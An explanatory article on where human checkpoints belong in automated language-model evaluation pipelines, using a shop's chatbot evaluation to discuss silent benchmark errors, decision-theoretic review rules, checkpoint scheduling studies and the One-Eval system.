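# Human checkpoints in automated evaluation of language models: which decisions a person should confirm and which can be automated

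## What an automated evaluation pipeline decides and what a human checkpoint is

Organisations that build or buy large language models use benchmarks to compare them. A benchmark is a set of test items, which are questions or tasks for the model, and a rule for scoring the responses. In an automated evaluation, software applies that rule, so no person judges whether an individual answer is right. "Automated evaluation" has this meaning in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union. Until recently, people still made nearly every other choice: which benchmarks to run, on which part of the data, with which settings, and what to conclude from the scores.

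They usually made those choices in a configuration file. An evaluation harness is a program that runs a benchmark described in such a file. lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* gives a complete example, in nine short lines, for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text. The person writing the file names the dataset, picks the portion to score, writes a template that joins passage and question into a prompt, and identifies the column with the right answers. The harness runs whatever the file describes, so that person also has to judge whether BoolQ suits the purpose.

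An automated evaluation pipeline takes a request in ordinary language and produces a finished report, with a language model making some of the choices in between. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline of this kind. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) presents another for testing agents, which are models that use tools over many steps.

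### One request, from sentence to report

Suppose an online shop has $2,000 to test three models for its customer support chat and will decide on the release at a meeting in two weeks. An employee types: "Which of these three models should run our support chat in English and Spanish? Keep it under $2,000."

The pipeline first turns this sentence into a structured record of capability, languages, models and money. In the sentence, "support" could mean explaining the returns policy, changing orders in the shop's database or calming angry customers. The sentence also leaves out the release meeting, which is the reason for the request. The evaluation objective is the question the evaluator wants answered, together with the decision that depends on the answer. Here it is probably something like "which model, if any, changes orders reliably enough in both languages to go live?" The request does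 not include "if any", and a ranking of the three models would not show whether even the best one is reliable enough.

Then the pipeline draws up a benchmark plan, which lists the benchmarks and the data and settings each will use. For order changes in English, tau-bench is an obvious candidate. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test in which a language model plays a customer with a goal, and the model under test has to resolve the request in conversation, calling tools and following a written company policy. The software library maseval lists 114 retail tasks in tau-bench and grades them by checking the final state of the database.

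The Spanish half of the objective is harder to cover. *Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer purchases in six languages, including Spanish, but it covers football tickets, which are the wrong trade for this objective. *La Leaderboard* (2025) has 22 Spanish datasets, but many of them test general comprehension, truthfulness or stereotypes. The pipeline could also machine-translate tau-bench. When Yano and colleagues tried this for Japanese, the test framework itself caused the failure in 54 of 342 retail conversations with one model, according to a language model that classified the failures. Their carefully localised version had 4 such failures. The main problem in the machine-translated version was that the tool descriptions were in Japanese while the tools still expected English arguments, which could easily happen in Spanish too. Coverage is how fully the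 chosen benchmarks test the parts of the objective, and none of these options covers the Spanish half well.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed the cost of one run of 50 airline-support tasks with Claude Opus 4.1 and got $74.99, about $1.50 a task. If the shop finds 114 suitable tasks in each of the two languages, running three models once at that price would take 684 conversations and cost roughly $1,026. Conversations vary from one attempt to the next, so a careful evaluator would want several trials of each task, but two trials would cost $2,052 and three would cost $3,078, both over budget. A constraint is a limit the evaluation must respect, such as budget, time, language or data licence. Applying one means choosing what to give up, which here could be a trial, a model, half the tasks or Spanish.

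The next decisions concern the benchmark's configuration, the technical settings it needs to run. Datasets are usually divided into a training split for teaching models, a validation split for tuning them, and a test split for the final score. The BoolQ file above uses the validation split for scoring. A subset is a named part of a dataset, such as the retail tasks or the Spanish ones. A field mapping connects the dataset's column names to the slots in the testing program, so that one column supplies the question and another the correct answer. These settings can greatly change the size of a test. SecBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, nominally has 47,910 questions. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) scored 661 of them, because only 3,000 are public and only 661 of those are in English.

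A metric is the formula that turns graded responses into a number. Suppose a model completes a certain order change 70% of the time, independently on each attempt. If the metric counts an item as solved when at least one of three attempts works, the model scores 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. If all three must work, it scores 0.7³, or 34%. The higher figure may matter to a programmer who can retry until the code passes its tests, but not to a customer who has received a wrong refund.

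Then the models run, and the pipeline keeps a log. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record that comes from using an AI system, including prompts, responses, tool calls and their results, timestamps and error codes. A pipeline's log should also include the pipeline's own decisions. The pipeline can grade some items mechanically, for example by checking whether the refund is in the database. Mechanical checks don't work for politeness, or for a correct explanation of the returns policy in words nobody foresaw. For those, the pipeline can use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, usually against a rubric of written criteria.

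Next, the pipeline combines the grades. Suppose model A passes 90% of the English tasks and 60% of the Spanish ones, and model B passes 78% and 76%. With equal weights, B leads 77 to 75. If four in five customers write in English and the weights match that share, A leads 84 to 77.6. If the pipeline scores each model only on its weaker language, B leads 76 to 60.

Writing the report also requires deciding whether to give Spanish a separate line, whether to mention the trials that the budget ruled out, whether to recommend a model in the last sentence, and how to treat uncertainty. With 228 conversations, a score of 77% has a margin of error of between five and six points either way, so B's two-point lead under equal weights is very weak evidence that B is better.

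Berriche and colleagues write the path from data to score as a chain of functions:

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

From the inside out, $D_b$ is the dataset of benchmark $b$, $P_b$ turns its items into prompts, $I_b$ gets responses from model $m$, $E_b$ extracts and scores the answers, and $A_b$ aggregates the scores. Whoever set up the test chose everything in the formula except the model. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, a single such choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. The formula leaves out the first and last steps in the shop's case, reading the request and writing the report.

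### Matters of purpose and matters of fact

Anyone with access to the files could check some of these choices, such as whether the column in the field mapping holds the correct answers. Others, such as how much weight to give Spanish-speaking customers, can't be settled from the data because they have no right answer until someone decides what the evaluation is for. Most steps involve both kinds of choice.

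| Decision | Depends on what the evaluator wants | Has a checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | What "support" includes; what the shop will do with the result | Whether the record holds both languages and the spending limit |
| Choosing benchmarks | Which parts of the objective matter most | Whether a benchmark has Spanish items and its data loads |
| Applying constraints | What to give up when money runs short | Whether the planned runs fit the budget |
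| Split, subset, field mapping | Which subset is close enough to the shop's trade | Whether the subset is in Spanish; whether the answer column holds the answers |
| Choosing metrics | Whether one success in three is good enough | Whether the code computes the metric in the plan |
| Running | Whether to measure typical use or the model's best performance | Whether every item produced a full prompt and a response |
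| Grading | What makes a reply acceptable | Whether the grader accepts a correct answer in an unusual format |
| Aggregating | The weight of Spanish against English | Whether empty and broken runs are in the count |
| Writing the report | Which comparison comes first | Whether the figures match the log |

### Loud and silent errors

If the pipeline requests a Spanish subset that does not exist, the program may crash. This is a loud error. It wastes an afternoon, but nobody releases a product because of it. If the loader instead falls back on English data, the run finishes with English scores in the Spanish column, and all three models appear to work well in both languages. This is a silent error, a mistake that lets the pipeline finish and produce a normal-looking result.

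*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar error. The team's software switched off the model's reasoning because no explicit flag was set. Four processors ran for four hours, generating responses for one test condition under the filename of another, without a crash or a warning. The team noticed because they had rerun a known baseline the same day, and it came out at 1.1% instead of the earlier 24%.

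Liu found a case much closer to the shop's. HAL is a public leaderboard for agents that includes the airline tasks of tau-bench, a benchmark that computes a score only when a conversation formally ends. One of HAL's agents, the Generalist, often sent a closing message and exited without triggering that ending, so the grader never ran and the system stored a failure. Only 51% of the Generalist's conversations were graded, against 98% for an agent written specially for the benchmark. The Generalist trailed by 13 points on the tasks that involve the database, but when Liu graded the missing conversations by the benchmark's own rule, the pooled gap closed to a tie. From the original scores, a reader could fairly have concluded that general-purpose agents are worse at customer service. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error.

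Silent errors can also inflate a model's score. The scoring code of tau-bench retried empty responses and excluded those that stayed empty. Yano and colleagues report that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of 150 airline conversations with an empty response and still scored 93.3. The score fell to 28.7 when such responses were counted as failures. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), accuracy on one set of stored answers rose from 0.232 to 0.566 under a looser extraction rule, because the stricter rule had rejected answers with a dollar sign before the number.

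These cases do not show how common such faults are. Liu examined only two leaderboards, but reasonably expects similar faults elsewhere because other evaluation software is put together in the same way. The cases do show why running without errors is poor evidence that a pipeline works. Zhou and colleagues count generated test code as a failure if it runs but returns constant scores, uses made-up data, or treats the model's own predictions as the answer key.

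The right check could have flagged all of these mistakes. For example, a column on HAL showing the share of conversations with a grade would have revealed the 51% immediately. But software can detect a mistake about purpose only if it can compare the choice with a written statement of what the shop wants. Otherwise, a plan that tests only English runs without errors, and so does an average that gives Spanish a fifth of the weight when the shop wanted half.

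### Four ways to involve a person

A checkpoint is a point in the pipeline where a person can see a decision and approve, edit or reverse it. Designers can build one in several ways, which differ mainly in when the person acts and how hard it is to change the decision.

With blocking approval, the pipeline waits until a person answers. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes software that compares each proposed action with a policy and halts for a decision if the policy requires review. In the shop's case, the screen might show the benchmark plan and its estimated cost, and no model would run until the employee clicked "approve", which could be the next day if they had already gone home.

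An editable plan lets the person change the decision as well as accept it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes users who edit the agent's plan directly from users who can only request changes and get a regenerated plan. Direct editing seems better for small corrections, since replacing "airline" with "retail" takes one edit, while a regenerated plan may also differ in other lines. The pipeline can wait for the edits, which makes the checkpoint blocking, or begin after a set time.

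With notice and the option to undo, the pipeline acts first, then shows what it has done and lets a person undo it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins for this purpose. If the action is already irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes, "the interaction is notification rather than control". In an evaluation, how reversible a decision is depends largely on where it falls in the chain. Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which reuses stored responses, from re-generation, which needs new ones. The employee can undo a bad weighting of Spanish in seconds, but undoing a wrong subset means paying for those conversations again.

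In the last form of checkpoint, a person reads a sample of the log after the run and can still correct the result or order a new run. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling passes, failures, items whose scores vary across attempts, runs that hit an error or a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. The reviewer sees real conversations, which a plan cannot show, but only after the shop has spent the money on the run.

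Designers can set any of these checkpoints in advance or let events trigger them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes both checkpoints written into the specification and requests that the software raises during a run when it encounters uncertainty or rising cost. In either case, the person can only judge what they are shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. For example, the shop's employee may approve "Ticket-Bench, Spanish" without ever learning that the loader opened the English subset.

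## Theory: when a question to a person is worth its cost

If the pipeline stopped for approval at all nine decisions in the shop's evaluation, the employee would have to do much of the work, but if it never stopped, it could spend about $1,000 on the wrong question. Decision theory suggests estimating the expected loss from stopping and from continuing at each decision, then choosing the option with the lower expected loss.

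### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this idea to LookOut, an add-on for the email program Outlook. LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that a user reading a message wanted to schedule a meeting. It then either opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

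Write $g$ for the probability that the user has the goal in question. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. If $A$ means that the software acts, $G$ means that the user has the goal, and $\neg$ means "not", the expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{act}) = g\,u(A,G) + (1-g)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{nothing}) = g\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-g)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

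Setting the two equal and solving for $g$ gives a threshold:

$$g^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The numerator is the harm done by an unwanted action. The second bracket in the denominator is the harm done by missing a wanted one. It is better to act if the probability that the action is wanted is above the threshold, and otherwise to do nothing. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half.

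The utility of asking depends on whether the user has the goal. Asking is usually slightly worse than acting if they do, because it interrupts them, but usually much better if they do not. The single threshold therefore becomes two, and asking is the best choice between them.

Suppose the pipeline in the shop's evaluation could add a test with angry customers, which the request did not mention. With invented utilities, adding a wanted test or leaving out an unwanted one is worth 1, leaving out a wanted test is worth 0, adding an unwanted one is worth 0.4, and asking is worth 0.9 whether or not the shop wants the test. The pipeline should then leave the test out if the chance that the shop wants it is below 10%, add it if the chance is above 83%, and ask in between. If the employee is busy and asking is worth 0.7, the pipeline should ask only when the chance is between 30% and 50%. If asking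 is worth less than 0.625, the pipeline should never ask, and should add the test whenever the chance exceeds 37.5%.

Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is then worse, and falls when the user is rushed, because inaction then does more harm. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly. A shop could do the same with an instruction like "ask me before spending more than $100", though choosing the amount still implies a judgment about when an interruption is worthwhile.

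Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less when uncertain, but to do it correctly. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, a pipeline that cannot determine what "support" includes could run ten conversations of each kind with one model, at about $15 per kind, and show the employee the results with its question.

In Horvitz's framework, the user knows the answer, and giving it resolves the uncertainty. That fits a question like "does support include changing orders?" better than a review where the pipeline shows the employee a finished benchmark plan and the employee has to notice what is missing.

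### Levels of automation

Software and people can divide a decision in more ways than Horvitz's three options. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out a ten-level scale that automation researchers still use. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the options, a short list, or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own. It always tells the person what it did at level 7, only if asked at level 8, only if it decides to at level 9, and never at level 10.

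A benchmark plan that can't run until a person approves it is at level 5, and one that starts after an hour without objections is at level 6. Acting first and then notifying a person who can undo the action is close to level 7, but the scale doesn't account for undoing, which matters a great deal in an evaluation.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that one system can have different levels of automation for different types of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. In the shop's pipeline, acquiring information includes searching for Spanish benchmarks and reading column names. Analysis includes pricing the runs and averaging the grades. Deciding includes picking the benchmarks or dropping a trial to save money, and carrying out those decisions includes running the models and sending the report.

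They thought designers could automate information gathering and analysis more than high-stakes decisions. For the shop, this suggests a high level of automation for pricing the runs and a lower one for choosing what to cut. But the same step often involves both gathering information and making a decision. A search that returns only English benchmarks limits the plan, even if the employee makes the final choice. The scale also can't be used to calculate whether level 5 is worth the employee's time for a particular decision.

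### A simple rule for reviews

A rough calculation needs five numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that the decision is wrong, $L$ the loss if the error stands, and $d$ the chance that a later automatic check reveals it. Without a review, the expected loss is $p(1-d)L$. The catch rate, $c$, is the share of real errors that a reviewer notices when shown the decision. A review lowers the expected loss to $p(1-c)(1-d)L$ but costs $r$. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule: ask when

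$$p \times c \times (1-d) \times L > r$$

The table works this out for two of the shop's decisions, with invented numbers and every cost in hours of staff time.

| Decision | p | c | d | L | Expected saving | Cost of review, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark coverage | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 40 | 4.56 | 0.25 |
| Field mapping | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.021 | 0.1 |
| Benchmark coverage, inattentive reviewer | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.228 | 0.25 |

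With the numbers in the first row, a fifteen-minute review of the plan saves more than four and a half hours on average. Software is unlikely to notice that a plan leaves out Spanish order changes, and the shop could lose a week's work as a result. Six minutes spent reviewing the field mapping save little more than one minute. An automatic check, such as running a few items with known answers, would probably find the error anyway, and the employee is not very good at reading column names.

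The third row shows the same plan with a reviewer who notices only 3% of errors. The saving falls to 0.228 hours, and the review no longer saves time overall. The break-even catch rate is about 3.3%, which seems easy to beat, though a person who clicks "approve" without reading catches none. How often real reviewers notice errors has to be measured, and it varies a lot with what they see.

For the field mapping, the reviewer's catch rate hardly matters, because even a perfect reviewer would save only 0.07 hours and the review takes 0.1. The automatic check matters much more. Without it, $d$ is zero, the saving rises to 0.21 hours, and the review is worth doing. The review is also worth doing if an undetected mapping error would waste 40 hours, as a gap in coverage does. The case for automating this decision therefore depends on a good check and a fairly small loss when the check fails.

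Among other simplifications, the rule ignores the chance that a reviewer "corrects" a decision that was right, which can reverse the result. Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, and it requires the miss and false-alarm rates of each. Suppose the employee spoils one in twenty sound plans, with the same loss of 40 hours and the same small chance of a later rescue. This loses 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 40, or 1.52 hours on average. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors is still well worth asking. A reviewer who catches 10% saves only 0.76 hours, so the review causes a net loss even if it takes no time.

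The rule also assumes that the reviewer and the software catch errors independently. If both mainly catch the same obvious errors, such as an answer column full of empty cells, the person adds less than the formula suggests. Finally, the factor $(1-d)$ treats an error as harmless once an automatic check has revealed it. A check that detects the wrong subset after the run prevents a wrong conclusion, but the run still has to be repeated. Accounting for that second run requires considering the order of the steps.

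### Where in the chain to ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise AI agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks, participants checked the result only at the end, which is how most commercial agents are designed to be used, and seven of the eight were unhappy with this. Participants handled errors in much the same way across tasks. They checked the result, and if it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. The researchers call this the confirmation–diagnosis–correction–redo pattern.

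The scheduling model built on this pattern looks for the pauses that minimise the user's total time. Each step has its own probability of being right, and once one step is wrong, so is everything after it. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and the next confirmation comes after step $j$. The expected remaining time is

$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{i,j}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{i,m}\,\big[t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\big]$$

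Here $P_{i,j}$ is the probability that all the steps from $i+1$ to $j$ are correct, $Q_{i,m}$ is the probability that the first error is at step $m$, and $V(k)$ is the lowest expected time from step $k$ to the end. The user always spends time on the confirmation. If all the steps are correct, the chain continues from step $j$. Otherwise the user inspects each step from $i+1$ to $m$ and explains the correction, the agent repeats steps $m$ to $j$, and the chain continues from the last correct step. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the chain to find the best next checkpoint from every position.

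In simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a confirmation after nearly every step when each step was right 70% of the time or less, and only one confirmation, at the end, when each step was right 99% of the time. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the confirmations clustered around them. The confirmations were further apart when each one took longer, or when diagnosing errors or redoing steps took less time.

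Zhou, Roy and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted its errors early, in the middle or late. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single confirmation at the end. The average time was 264.7 seconds with the single confirmation and 228.9 seconds with the checkpoints, a reduction of 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints.

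Almost all of the saving came from early errors, where the checkpoints cut total time by about 29%. They saved about 2% for errors in the middle and added 4.5% for late errors. Participants spent more time confirming overall, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to think about.

The test supports early checks more strongly than it supports the exact size of the saving. Every task in the paired comparison contained an error, so the saving would be smaller with an agent that often gets everything right. Early checks were also compared with a single check at the end, which is the least favourable schedule for early errors. The paper's simulations include other schedules and suggest that the number of checks matters more than their exact position, at least when the steps are alike. With a suitable number of checks, placing them at random took only slightly longer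 than following the model's schedule.

The steps of an evaluation differ much more in how hard they are to redo. The shop's pipeline can rebuild a benchmark plan in minutes, but running it takes 684 conversations and about $1,000. Checking beforehand is more useful when a step is expensive to redo, so one confirmation just before the models run looks better than a separate approval for each planning step. The person could confirm the benchmarks, the languages and anything cut to fit the budget. The weight given to Spanish can be decided after the run, because changing it requires no new conversations.

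Questions about the objective should probably come earlier. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at different points in the run. On tool-use tasks where the goal was left unclear, agents that never received the missing information solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 80% for agents that had it from the start. The figure was 78% when agents received it after a tenth of the expected number of actions, and 50% after three tenths. After seven tenths, there was no gain over never receiving it.

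Other clarifications stayed useful for longer. When the instructions did not identify the data source, clarifying it halfway through the run still raised the share of tasks solved from 33% to 36%. In software repair tasks, supplying a missing constraint raised the share from 56% to 68% even nine tenths of the way through. Some of these groups were small, the tasks were not evaluations, and the models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. Still, an evaluation pipeline would plausibly also have trouble correcting a misreading of the request after building a plan around it.

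Leaving the timing to the agent did not work well. In 300 sessions where agents were free to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically around halfway, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A fixed checkpoint at the start to confirm the objective seems safer than relying on the agent to notice that it needs to ask.

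### One person, several agents

A fifteen-minute review can delay a pipeline for much longer, because the reviewer may have gone home or may be supervising several agents that all need an answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search existing records for that information or do work that does not depend on it. It can also submit a question, which stays in a queue until the reviewer answers it. The reviewer is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. The model has separate penalties for delay, each search, the interruption a question causes, and the time the answer takes.

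Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search finds an existing answer half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If the earlier searches fail, the second has a 21% chance and the fourth 8%. So the agent should search for a while and then ask, depending on how large a loss the interruption causes. In one example, a period of delay and an answer each count as a loss of 1 unit. The agent should then ask immediately if an interruption counts as a loss of up to 1.5 units, and only after three failed searches if it counts as 8.

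Wang and colleagues show that judging such a system by how few questions it asks can be misleading. Suppose two agents are identical except that one still has some independent work to do. That agent may do better to ask straight away, because the person can answer while it works, whereas a search would take time away from the work. In the paper's example, the extra work makes it right for the agent to ask more often, and the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

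Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect. If an agent must stop searching in order to ask, it puts off its question while the search looks promising. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question once it finds the answer, it has less reason to wait. In a second example, withdrawal again raises the chance of a human answer from 50% to 75%, yet the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55.

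In the shop's case, the pipeline might need the share of customers who write in Spanish. It could send the question to the employee and meanwhile check that the datasets load, calculate prices and search old support reports. If a report has the figure, the pipeline withdraws the question. The old reports are unlikely to show whether Spanish should count for more than its share of customers, so the pipeline waits for the employee's answer to that question. It can still prepare the data in the meantime, but it should not start conversations that might turn out to be useless.

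With several agents, it also becomes harder to decide which question the person should answer first. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. No fixed priority score for each task can produce both orders.

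Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and between 18% and 31% lower than that of three simple rules. The advantage depends on the person being hard to reach. In a case study with language-model agents making purchasing decisions, the policy did no better than always asking when the person was always available and searches had a high cost. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, it reduced the cost by 11% on average, although the results varied widely and there were only ten sets of tasks. An employee supervising one evaluation from their desk probably does not need such a policy.

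### Numbers that nobody has in advance

All of these calculations need inputs that the people running a real pipeline would have to guess. LookOut had its 1,000 example messages, but a team that evaluates a chatbot twice a year has no comparable record of how often its benchmark plans miss something important. The team can use error rates from controlled tests of pipelines, and studies of how often reviewers catch errors, but these come from other tasks and other people.

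Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest starting with accuracy figures from benchmarks and updating them as the agent succeeds or fails. In an evaluation pipeline, this would overestimate accuracy because silent errors would be counted as successes. If the field mapping is right in 80% of runs and half of the errors stay hidden, the recorded accuracy will be 90%. The schedule would then include fewer checks, which would leave even more errors hidden. To correct the estimate, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the decisions that seemed correct.

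The models also assume that people are more reliable than they are. In the scheduling model, a user who inspects a wrong result always recognises it, and once the user has confirmed a step, everything before it is treated as correct. Later diagnosis would therefore miss any error in a plan that the employee approved without much thought. Even in the study that inspired the model, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they had noticed that something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it later.

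Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly and that everything the agents find in a successful search is correct. When they tested the policy with the wrong probabilities, the average cost stayed within 1% of the optimum, although in the worst case it was about 10% above. They did not test wrong answers, which are a serious possibility here. An employee who picks "equal weights" because it sounds fair may not have considered that four in five customers write in English.

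The loss $L$ may be the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what the shop will do with the result. An estimate of 40 hours is far too high if the comparison is only for an internal slide, and probably too low if it decides whether a chatbot can issue refunds to every Spanish-speaking customer. The employee's original request did not mention the release meeting, so the pipeline could not have determined which case applied. This is another reason to ask first what decision the evaluation is for, since the answer improves the estimate of $L$ for every later question.

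## Published designs and official guidance: where they place the person

Shen and colleagues published One-Eval in March 2026, and it works much like the pipeline in the shop's example. They say users can confirm benchmark coverage, constraints and reporting preferences. Some other systems involve a person only at the start or the end, while official guidance lists many more things for human evaluators to settle and check.

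### From one sentence to a report

In One-Eval, a language model first reads the request and fills in a record with seven fields. Three are yes-or-no fields for whether the user wants an evaluation at all, whether it involves images or other media, and whether the user is supplying a dataset. The other four hold the domain, any benchmarks the user named, the location of the model, and a free-text "special request". For the shop, the domain might be customer support, while the two languages and the $2,000 would have to go into the free text. The record has no field for the decision that depends on the result, so if the employee mentioned the release meeting, that would have to go into the free text too.

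One-Eval then searches a gallery of 77 benchmarks, which Shen and colleagues built from public datasets after removing any that failed to load or run from start to finish. It scores how closely each benchmark's description matches the request. If too few score above a threshold, it also searches Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

The live search therefore depends on the number of good matches, regardless of what they cover. If the target is three benchmarks and One-Eval finds three English customer service tests that score well, it may never look for a Spanish one. One-Eval then drops benchmarks that overlap, cost too much or cannot run, and shows the user the remaining plan.

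Once the user approves the plan, One-Eval configures each benchmark. For popular benchmarks, it has a registry of settings that experts have checked. For others, it infers the settings from the dataset's description and column names. It uses the test split, or the validation split if there is no test split. If a benchmark has several subsets, One-Eval picks one that looks representative from its name and description. It also checks that the question and answer fields exist and that the chosen split contains answers. These checks would catch an empty answer column, but not wrong answers or an English subset chosen for a Spanish test.

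One-Eval uses the metric the user has set for a benchmark, if there is one. Otherwise a language model reads the dataset's description and some examples, then chooses a metric from a library. If the model fails to produce a valid choice, the system falls back on fixed rules or a default so that the run can continue, which could leave the user with a metric that neither they nor the model chose. Some metrics in the library are rough substitutes. One compares a program's text with a reference solution when there are no tests to run. A program can closely resemble the reference solution and still crash, so a user who cares about working code would probably want to know about the substitution.

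The finished report has three layers. Charts summarize the model's capabilities, a diagnostic part groups failures by likely cause, and tables link the scores to individual answers. An employee who doubted the Spanish score could trace it to the conversations behind it.

### What the user can change

One-Eval shows the user its plan with a short reason for each benchmark, such as a match with the domain. The user can approve the plan, edit it, refine the request or add their own benchmark. If the user changes the request, the system searches again. The checkpoint is blocking, so the system continues only when the user confirms a plan.

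Adding a benchmark may be the most useful of these options for the shop, because public benchmarks cover Spanish order changes poorly. The employee could supply old Spanish support cases whose correct outcomes the shop already knows.

Shen and colleagues put a checkpoint here because choosing benchmarks is open-ended and a bad match can invalidate the results. They write that users typically need only light interactions, which keep the automation aligned with the evaluation objective. That is plausible, but they don't report how long users take or how often users change a plan. They also say little about how a user would approve reporting preferences.

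The reasons next to each benchmark explain why it is in the plan, but they give the employee limited help in finding what is missing. To judge coverage, the employee would need a list of each part of the request with its benchmarks, which would show that Spanish order changes have none.

Approval also comes before One-Eval chooses the final split and subset. The system stores these settings and lets the user inspect or refine them, but Shen and colleagues do not describe a similar approval step for them.

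### A plan for "light reasoning"

The paper follows one request through the system. The user wants broad coverage of general knowledge and a check on whether the model can handle "some light reasoning". One-Eval's plan includes five benchmarks:

- MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions
- CommonsenseQA, which has questions about everyday situations
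- GSM8K, which has grade-school mathematics word problems
- MATH-500, which has 500 problems from mathematics competitions

MATH-500 is the obvious benchmark to question, because few people would call competition mathematics light reasoning. A model that does badly on it could get a low reasoning score in the overview even if it handles everyday problems well. But today's best models solve these problems easily, so a user testing one of them may not mind. Whether the benchmark belongs in the plan depends on the model and on what the user meant by "light", which One-Eval cannot determine from the dataset.

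A reviewer might also ask why include both GSM8K and MATH-500, when both test mathematics. If the user is choosing a model to summarise meetings, tests of following an argument or noticing a contradiction would probably be more relevant. MMLU and GSM8K may also be too easy to separate two strong models. That would matter if the user wants to compare models but not if they only want to rule out a bad one, and the request doesn't say which.

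A plan can list a benchmark by name without showing which part of it will be run. Shen and colleagues report which splits One-Eval used for GSM8K, MATH-500 and TruthfulQA (the validation split for TruthfulQA, which has no test split), but not which part of MMLU it used. To test broad general knowledge, the user needs many of MMLU's 57 subjects, but One-Eval's policy is to pick one representative subset. If it picked high school geography, for example, the plan would still list "MMLU" and the run would still finish.

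### One hundred requests without a person

Shen and colleagues also ran One-Eval, without human corrections, on 100 requests about reasoning, mathematics, code, safety, retrieval and factual questions. Each run stopped just before the tested model would have started answering. A request could pass a stage only if it had passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Requests that passed | Failures at this stage |
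|---|---|---|
| The system understood the request and found at least one benchmark | 99 | 1 |
| Subset, split and field mapping were also correct | 85 | 14 |
| Task type and metrics were also in place | 84 | 1 |

The median request took about 11.4 minutes, which is useful for someone who would otherwise spend an afternoon finding datasets and writing configuration files. The wait is also long enough for the employee to start doing something else before a checkpoint appears.

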